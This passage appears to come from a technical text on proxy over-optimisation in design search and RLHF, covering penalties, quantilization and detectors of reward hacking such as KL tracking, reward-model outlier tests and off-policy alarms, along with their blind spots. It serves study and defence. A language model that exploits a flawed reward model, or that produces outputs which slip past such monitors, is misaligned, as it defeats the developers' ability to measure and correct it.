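A strong enough penalty prevents exploitation by blocking any change. A design search then returns the best design already measured, and a language model stays at its reference policy. The search misses the better candidate it would otherwise have found. Users see when a chosen candidate fails, but they rarely notice this loss because they never build the candidates that the penalty ruled out.

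### Rejecting good candidates along with exploits

Suppose the best measured robot is worth 0.75 and a search finds two new ones, both at distance 1 from the data. One is sound, with a proxy score and true value of 1.5. The other is an exploit that scores 2.0 but is worth 0. A distance penalty of strength λ lowers both scores by λ. The search returns the exploit when λ is below 1.25 and the old robot when λ is above it, but never the sound robot. Squaring the distance or using any other function of it doesn't help, because both robots still lose the same amount. The designer needs other information to tell them apart, such as disagreement within an ensemble or a physical test.

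Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, raise a similar objection to an earlier method that adds a chi-squared penalty to best-of-n sampling. That method's accuracy did not fall as n grew, but it rarely beat plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Yu, Wu and Block instead lower each answer's score separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then use its error on a new answer as the penalty.

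They tested this on GSM8K mathematics problems, choosing among 512 answers to each. A penalty weight of 0 uses only the reward model, and a weight of 1 ignores it:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |

Too much caution lowered the score by 1.2 points here, while too little lowered it by 9.8. On two harder sets of problems, ignoring the reward model worked best, scoring 11.9% on MATH-500 and 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 10.1% and 11.0% for the combined score. Overriding a proxy does little harm when the proxy is poor. But this penalty also measures unfamiliarity, so it can reject a correct answer written in an unusual way. Part of its benefit may come from favouring answers in the required format.

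Combining two defences can also make training too conservative. For example, optimising against Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model produced better summaries without a KL penalty than with one.

### The gap between the data and the best designs

Many designs have several objectives, such as an electric motor's efficiency and its noise. The best attainable trade-offs form the *Pareto front*, where improving one objective makes another worse. Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, measure how far a data set lies from this front. For each measured design, they take its objective values y, find the nearest point Π(y) on the front, and average the squared distance:

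s(P) = E_{y∼P} ‖y − Π(y)‖²

If P_data and P_new are the distributions of objective values for the data and for a method's proposals, then

s(P_new) ≥ s(P_data) − d(P_new, P_data)

The term d is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen class, which must include the squared distance to the front. If the data have a shift of 0.5 and d is 0.1, the proposals' average squared distance from the front is at least 0.4. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, since proposals can't be closer to the front than the data are unless their objective values differ from the data's.

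The inequality concerns the objective values of designs, and a search can sometimes reach new values by recombining familiar features. It therefore does not prove that good designs must look unfamiliar. The inequality applies most directly to generative models trained to reproduce the data.

Holly and colleagues compared such models with evolutionary searches on learned proxies. They used standard test functions and increased the shift in steps by removing the best trade-offs from the data. The error in the table is the average amount by which proposals fall short of the front.

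| Method | Error, shift of 0.461 | Error, shift of 0.632 | Distance from data, shift of 0.461 | Distance from data, shift of 0.632 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Evolutionary | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

As the best designs moved further from the data, the evolutionary searches followed them while the generative models stayed near the data. The generative models' error rose by 0.13 and the evolutionary searches' by 0.06, though the evolutionary increase was larger in relative terms (55% against 39%). Staying near the data can't fully explain the generative models' larger error, because at the smallest shift their error was three times as large even though both kinds of method were equally far from the data.

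The paper's appendix also compares conservative objective models with plain proxies under the same evolutionary search. The conservative models had larger average errors on both families of test functions, 0.30 against 0.21 and 0.29 against 0.20. On hypervolume, which measures how much of the objective space a set of designs dominates, they ranked better on one family and worse on the other. These results need checking, because the conservative models have the same scores and standard deviations as two other methods on many tasks, and separate runs would be unlikely to produce such matches.

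### Conservative training before an online phase

Developers often train a policy on fixed data and then continue training it online against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conservative first stage hurts, although it should help because the policy starts near answers that the reward model can judge.

Researchers trained the language model Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of the penalty strength β. They then trained each version online on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. The true objective was the share of correct final answers.

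The damage measure uses two ratios, the proxy reward divided by its starting value and the accuracy divided by its starting value. Damage is the first ratio minus the second, summed over the run wherever that difference is positive.

| β in offline training | Damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The proposed explanation has three steps:

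1. A high β lowers the policy's entropy, so its answers become less varied.
2. The answers crowd into a narrow region where the reward models disagree more.
3. Online training exploits that disagreement.

The paper's measurements give little support to the first step. The three policies had almost the same entropy before online training, between 0.81 and 0.82. During online training, the most conservative policy gained a little entropy and the least conservative lost a little. The appendix derives that entropy rises or stays level as β increases, which contradicts the claim the derivation is supposed to prove.

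Disagreement increased with β, but the answers moved closer to the reward models' training data, with the typical distance falling from about 0.175 at the lowest β to about 0.163 at the highest. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this result but still describe the answers in their conclusion as pushed away from those data.

The damage measure is a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy had grown by a larger factor than the proxy reward. The paper interprets this as the proxy overrating the answers, but its formula implies the reverse. At the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant included only to avoid division by zero. With that divisor, a later accuracy of about 36% would give roughly the reported gap. The damage score counts only positive gaps,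 so a run can improve greatly and still receive a positive score.

The experiment also scaled the weight of the KL penalty in online training in proportion to the β used offline, so we can't tell which stage caused the difference. With only three settings, damage would rise with β at every step by chance one time in six, so the reported significance of p < 0.05 can't be right. The paper reports no repeat runs. It recommends keeping β below about 1.08, based on a curve with three coefficients fitted to three points, but such a curve would pass through almost any rising results.

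A conservative start may not prevent later exploitation, especially when the online reward model differs from the preferences used offline. But one model and one task are not enough to show that conservatism made exploitation worse. A better test would keep the online penalty constant, repeat each run with several seeds and report plain accuracy.

In experiments with conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning method, *ANCHOR* (2026) found that keeping a strong conservative term during online training can limit final performance. Leaving the offline data out of online training often caused performance to drop sharply at the start. A developer who can keep replaying that data can therefore use it to protect early performance without keeping the full penalty throughout.

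*Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a researcher's blog post, argues that actions outside the data are uncertain but not inherently bad, and that giving them almost no probability prevents later training from discovering useful ones. If a policy gives a useful action a probability of one in a million, the action has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. At one in a thousand, it would appear about 100 times.

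### Weighing missed gains against bad candidates

Pessimism protects against missed gains only where the data cover good options well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows this with a choice between a few options, each with an estimated reward and an error margin. If all the margins are valid, the option with the highest lower limit (the estimate minus the margin) is worse than the best option by at most twice the best option's margin. A margin of 0.1 therefore limits the loss to 0.2, but an excellent design far from the data might have a margin of 5, which would make the guarantee almost worthless.

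Theory gives no general reason to prefer pessimism. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that, for choices among options based on a fixed dataset, suitably adjusted optimistic and pessimistic rules are equally good by a standard worst-case measure. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that the best policy for average reward takes the option with the highest expected reward given the data. This expected reward accounts for uncertainty through a prior, as in Smith and Winkler's correction, so it differs from the raw proxy score. The result assumes that the prior is right.

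A proxy can also rarely overrate candidates and still miss the best ones. Ma and Zhao prove that if a proxy overrates at most a fraction p of candidates by more than τ, the highest-scoring of N candidates is worth at least its score minus τ with probability at least 1 − Np. For p = 0.0001 and N = 100, that probability is at least 99%. A proxy that gives every candidate the lowest possible score meets this condition with p = 0, but it cannot help choose between them.

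Whether to accept an uncertain candidate depends on what failure costs. Suppose an unfamiliar robot has a chance p of being worth 2, and the known robot is worth 0.75, so success gains G = 1.25. If failure costs L compared with keeping the known robot, trying the new one pays on average when

p > L/(G + L)

- If the designer can test the robot and discard it, with a failed test costing 0.05, a 4% chance of success is enough.
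- If the designer has to use the robot and a failed one is worth 0, the chance must exceed 38%.
- If a failed robot also destroys equipment worth 10, the chance must exceed 90%.

Protein design shows why a smaller improvement can be the right choice. In 2021, *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* described five new versions of a protein, designed at increasing distances from the training data. Only the nearest was soluble when produced. Five proteins are too few to locate a safe distance, but each failure used up laboratory work. Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, added a penalty for uncertain predictions to a search. On fluorescent proteins, the penalised search produced fewer pathological sequences than the same search without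 the penalty. It also found antibody variants that bound more strongly to their target, so the penalty still allowed improvement.

Conservative methods can also do worse than plain imitation when the logged behaviour is already good. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a method without pessimism scored 24.7%, two conservative methods scored about 92%, and plain imitation of the logged actions scored 96.8%. A developer with a log that good should compare a conservative method with imitation as well as with unrestricted optimisation.

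*Quantilization*, a method introduced by Jessica Taylor, makes the effect of cost on the best penalty strength explicit. It takes the actions that a reference policy might choose, keeps the share q with the highest proxy scores, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its reference probability. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the guarantee for harms that the proxy leaves out. If these cost at most k on average under the reference policy, then

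average true value ≥ average proxy score of the top share q − k/q

A smaller q raises the proxy score but also raises the possible harm. For an illustration, suppose that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the top share averages 1 − q/2. The guarantee is then highest at q = √(2k), up to a limit of 1. If the reference policy does something harmful once in 10,000 actions, the best share depends on the cost of that action:

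| Cost of the harmful action | Best share q | Guarantee at the best q | Guarantee for imitation, q = 1 | Guarantee at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.48 | −1.0 |
| 800 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.42 | −7.0 |
| 3,200 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 | −31.0 |

Pure imitation gives up as much as optimising ten times too hard when the size of the harm is 50. If the harm is 3,200, imitation is nearly optimal and hard optimisation risks a huge loss.

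This compromise works only if the proxy never underrates an action by more than a known amount. Carey proves that if the proxy can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only up to some maximum, the best guarantee comes from either full optimisation or pure imitation. This is because, in the reference policy's average, a few undervalued actions could offset widespread harm, so a good average no longer shows that most actions are safe.

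Carey also tested quantilization on a car-driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed proxy. It beat full optimisation on all three. It clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

In practice, few users know k. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the expected error is hard to estimate, and that reducing q can seem to improve performance until a sudden failure. In the example, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 actions would probably not appear in the first 1,000, so a user who relied on those results would set q too low.

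## Checking for exploitation before using the result

Suppose a penalised search has finished and the designer can still make about 20 true measurements. Measuring the 20 highest-scoring designs would show whether they are good, but not whether a different penalty or an earlier stop would have given better ones. Spreading the measurements over several penalty strengths and several points along each search is more informative. Repeating the search with a weaker and a stronger penalty takes computing time but no measurements.

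### Spending twenty measurements

In this invented example, the designer starts from the two designs with the highest recorded scores, runs the search from each at three penalty strengths, and saves the designs reached after 20, 50 and 100 steps. That gives 18 new designs. The remaining two of the 20 measurements go to the starting designs, as controls. Their recorded scores are probably too high, because the designer picked them for those scores. Test conditions may also have changed since then. The designer measures all 20 designs in random order so that a gradual drift in the equipment doesn't look like a trend.

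Each gain below is relative to the new measurement of the design's own starting point:

| Penalty | Steps | Predicted gain | Two measured gains | Average measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weak | 50 | 1.4 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weak | 100 | 2.6 | −0.3, −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Medium | 20 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 50 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 100 | 1.6 | 0.0, 0.6 | 0.3 |
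| Strong | 20 | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Strong | 50 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 100 | 0.7 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 |

The spread within the nine pairs implies a standard deviation of 0.31 for a single gain. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only when two averages, or a prediction and a measurement, differ by at least about 0.7.

By that standard, the proxy clearly overrates the designs at 100 steps under the weak penalty (by 3.2) and the medium one (by 1.3). The weak-penalty search also clearly got worse after step 50. But the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 under the medium penalty and the differences between the three best averages could be noise. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.1 would take about 150 designs per setting. The top average is also likely to be too high. Even if all nine settings were equally good, the best-looking one would appear about 0.3 better than it is.

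The strong penalty at 100 steps is a reasonable choice here. Its measured gain is indistinguishable from the best, its prediction was about right, and there is no sign yet of a decline that would make the exact stopping point critical. Rare failures remain possible, because even 20 sound designs from a single setting would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%.

For a language model, a true measurement is usually a person's choice between two answers, and 20 such choices give only a rough estimate of the win rate. A policy that wins 14 of 20 comparisons could have a true win rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. Reliably detecting a win rate of 55% takes nearly 800 comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends supplementing human judgements with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

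Every version should answer the same prompts, because a difference in prompts can look like exploitation. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 LessWrong post, describes small language models trained to play Wordle and scored by how quickly they solved games. One model appeared to exploit a flawed proxy, because its true score was 0.051 below the baseline's. The author then found that different models had been playing different secret words. Two retrained copies, tested on a shared list of words, differed from the baseline by −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result.

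The same post shows that a crude measure of true performance can miss the damage. Another model solved 64.5% of games, compared with the baseline's 53.0%, but it took longer. Its combined score for speed and success fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

Checks of this kind can also run during training. *EvalStop* (2026) ends RLHF runs when scores on separate evaluations show over-optimisation. In a simulation, 98% of its alarms were correct and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs. Simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed point or when the training loss levels off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many bad ones. The method has not yet been tested on real training records.

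### Checks that use no true measurements

A *second proxy*, trained on data not used to train the first, can score the final candidates. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good candidates, the chosen one scores about 3.2 too high on the proxy that selected it. A second proxy with independent errors would score it correctly on average. Splitting the data leaves less to train each proxy. The check also misses any error that both proxies share, as ensemble members often do, and it stops being independent once the designer uses it to choose between many runs.

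*Distance from the data* shows which candidates need the most scrutiny. The designer can compare each candidate's distance to its nearest measured neighbour with the same distance for held-out designs. A distant candidate can still be good. In the leg-length example, the best robot has legs twice as long as any measured robot's. Candidates close to the data still need checking, because the labels may be wrong.

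For a language model, developers can track the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference in both directions. Forward KL is averaged over the reference's answers, and reverse KL is averaged over the new policy's. If forward KL is much larger than reverse KL, the policy has probably lost variety, as in the *ARMOR* experiments.

Reverse and forward KL can both stay small while an exploit becomes much more common. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million answers and the new policy produces it once in a hundred. Reverse KL is then 0.08 nats and forward KL is 0.01. Reading the highest-scoring answers would expose this exploit much sooner than tracking either KL divergence.

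### Signals inside the reward model

A reward model's internal representation of an answer may be unusual even when its score is not. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model to compress each answer into a short vector that keeps only what predicts people's preferences. The vectors for answers that exploited the reward model tended to lie far from the others, so the paper used the separation between clusters to detect exploitation.

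Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace that alarm with a statistical test:

1. Collect answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of their vectors.
2. For an answer from the current policy with vector s, compute D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This is the squared distance from the mean, adjusted for how widely the original answers spread in each direction.
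3. Flag the answer if an ordinary one would have so large a D² less than 1% of the time, assuming that the original vectors follow a normal distribution.
4. Report the share of flagged answers.

About 1% of ordinary answers should be flagged by chance, so a share well above that is a warning sign of exploitation. In experiments with four language models, the share of flagged answers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as answers that exploited the proxy appeared. Miao and colleagues suggest using this share to decide when to stop training early or to choose settings.

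The most important gap in the evidence is that the tests do not show whether the alarm would catch a new kind of exploit, because GPT-4 labelled the exploits using a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point of the question. A good answer could also trigger the alarm if it was unlike anything the original model wrote. The alarm also depends on the special training, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to exploits.

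Miao and colleagues also penalise the distance during reinforcement learning by subtracting a multiple of D from the reward. The flagged share then falls, but this is no longer independent evidence of less exploitation, because training directly reduces the quantity that the alarm measures. A developer who uses the penalty therefore needs a different check.

### An alarm from logged games

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would score using only logs from an old one. It averages the rewards from the logged games, weighting each game by the probability of its moves under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. When the policies differ greatly, a few games get nearly all the weight and the effective sample size drops sharply. The Wordle post tested whether that drop could be used to detect exploitation.

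The old policy, a half-billion-parameter model, played 2,000 logged games with a vocabulary of 156 words. The flawed proxy gave too much credit for letters that were in the word but in the wrong place. Seven attempts, including one with no KL penalty, failed to produce exploitation with reinforcement learning, so the author trained the exploiting models to imitate a scripted player. The alarm went off when the effective sample size fell below 5% of the logged games.

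| New policy | Effective sample size | Moves that the old policy hardly ever made |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | 64% | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, no exploitation | 48% | 2% |
| Worse on both proxy and true score | 12% | 12% |
| Better on both | 3% | 1% |
| Higher proxy, true score unchanged (the withdrawn result) | 0% | 12% |
| Three exploiting policies | 0% | 15–16% |

The alarm flagged all three exploiting policies, but it also flagged the policy that had genuinely improved and did not flag the one that had become worse. That failure did little harm, because the logs still gave an estimate of 0.365 for the worse policy's proxy score, close to the actual 0.355. The author then compared an exploiting policy with a harmless one at a similar distance from the old policy. None of six statistics passed a test, fixed in advance, of whether they detected exploitation rather than distance.

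The last column separates the groups better, but the author calls it a candidate pattern rather than a detector. The pattern is less convincing because the withdrawn model made as many unusual moves as the bad policy, although its true score had not fallen. The post lists further limits: one small model, one random seed for the log-based estimates, a single flawed proxy, games of at most six turns, and exploiting policies that imitated a script instead of emerging from training. In practice, the pattern can help decide which policies to test directly first.

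### When to stop adjusting the penalty

A stronger penalty can make measured gains peak later, but it adds no information about where better candidates are. If the peak is about equally high at every penalty strength and still too low to be useful, further tuning is unlikely to help. The budget is then better spent on new labels in the region the search reached, and the 18 measurements in the example already provide some.

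Kim and colleagues describe offline optimisation as active learning with zero rounds of new measurements, and suggest combining the two. While new measurements are still possible, the designer measures candidates that are both promising and uncertain. After that, a conservative search uses everything learned to pick the final design. A few measurements should be kept out of the training data for a final check.

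Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with language models. In each of four rounds, a gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and a new reward model learned from the labels. PPO then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against that reward model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero at KL divergences above about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences if each round restarted from the original model.

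Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 labels also did far better than the first round, which had at least as many labels, so part of the benefit came from which samples were labelled. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained. Restarting the policy also mattered, because policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

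Wolf and colleagues fixed the KL penalty at a very weak 0.0001, so their experiment does not show how much of the first-round collapse a stronger penalty would have prevented. The gold-model experiments of 2022 give an indirect comparison. In those experiments, more preference data raised the gold scores, while a KL penalty only acted like early stopping. A direct test would give one team new labels and another the same budget for choosing the penalty strength.

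### Reweighting the old labels

Without new labels, a designer can still retrain the proxy with more weight on the data nearest the search. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, do this after each round of the search. They weight each measured design x by p_search(x)/p₀(x), its probability under the current search model divided by its probability under a model of the original data.

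In the leg-length example, fitting the line only to robots with lengths between 0.4 and 0.5 lowers its slope from 1.5 to 1.1. A 50-step search then ends at a length of 1.6, with a true performance of 0.64 instead of 0, still below the starting robot's 0.75. One new measurement at a length of 1.5 would be more useful. The original line predicts 2.29 at that length, but the measurement would return 0.75, the same as the starting robot.

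Fannjiang and Listgarten tested six search methods on superconductor design, with and without reweighting. Reweighting raised the median critical temperature of the most promising designs by between 8 and 33 degrees. With CbAS, it raised the share of those designs that beat the best training example from 0.11% to 3.78%. The true objective in these tests was itself a learned model, so real materials might not show the same gains. The weights become unreliable as the search moves away from the training data, because fewer measurements count. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest tracking the effective sample size and skipping retraining when it gets too small.

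Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to reward models. On Reddit summaries, a one-billion-parameter policy had a win rate of 62.9% with ordinary PPO and 73.6% after two rounds of reweighting, averaged over three seeds. In a single-seed comparison, tuning the KL penalty improved ordinary PPO but did not close the gap.

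The reweighting may not be the main reason for the improvement. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each round. In a separate single-seed test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and reweighting brought it to 68.6% after one round and 71.7% after two. The weights were also almost equal, because the method raises each probability ratio to the power 0.001 to keep the weights stable. Even a ratio of 10²⁰ becomes a weight of only 1.05.

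*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers without new labels, and reports faster training and better results on new prompts. Neither approach can correct a bias in the original labels.

### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted gain rises while measured gain falls | Exploitation | Go back to an earlier stop or a stronger penalty |
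| Measured gain peaks at the same low level at every penalty strength | The data contain too little about better candidates | Label candidates where the search went, retrain, and restart the search |
| Known designs also measure below their records | Changed test conditions, or records that were lucky | Correct the baseline before judging new designs |
| A second proxy scores the winners much lower | Errors specific to the first proxy | Measure the candidates on which the two disagree most |
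| Proxies agree, but measured gain is low | A shared error or biased labels | Get labels from an independent source |
| The average proxy score jumps while the median barely moves | A few extreme scores, possibly from heavy-tailed errors | Read the top-scoring answers and consider capping the reward |
| Forward KL is large and reverse KL small | The policy has lost some of its earlier abilities | Test those abilities and add reference answers to training |
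| Predictions are accurate, but gains are small | The penalty may be too strong | Weaken it in steps, measuring a few candidates at each |
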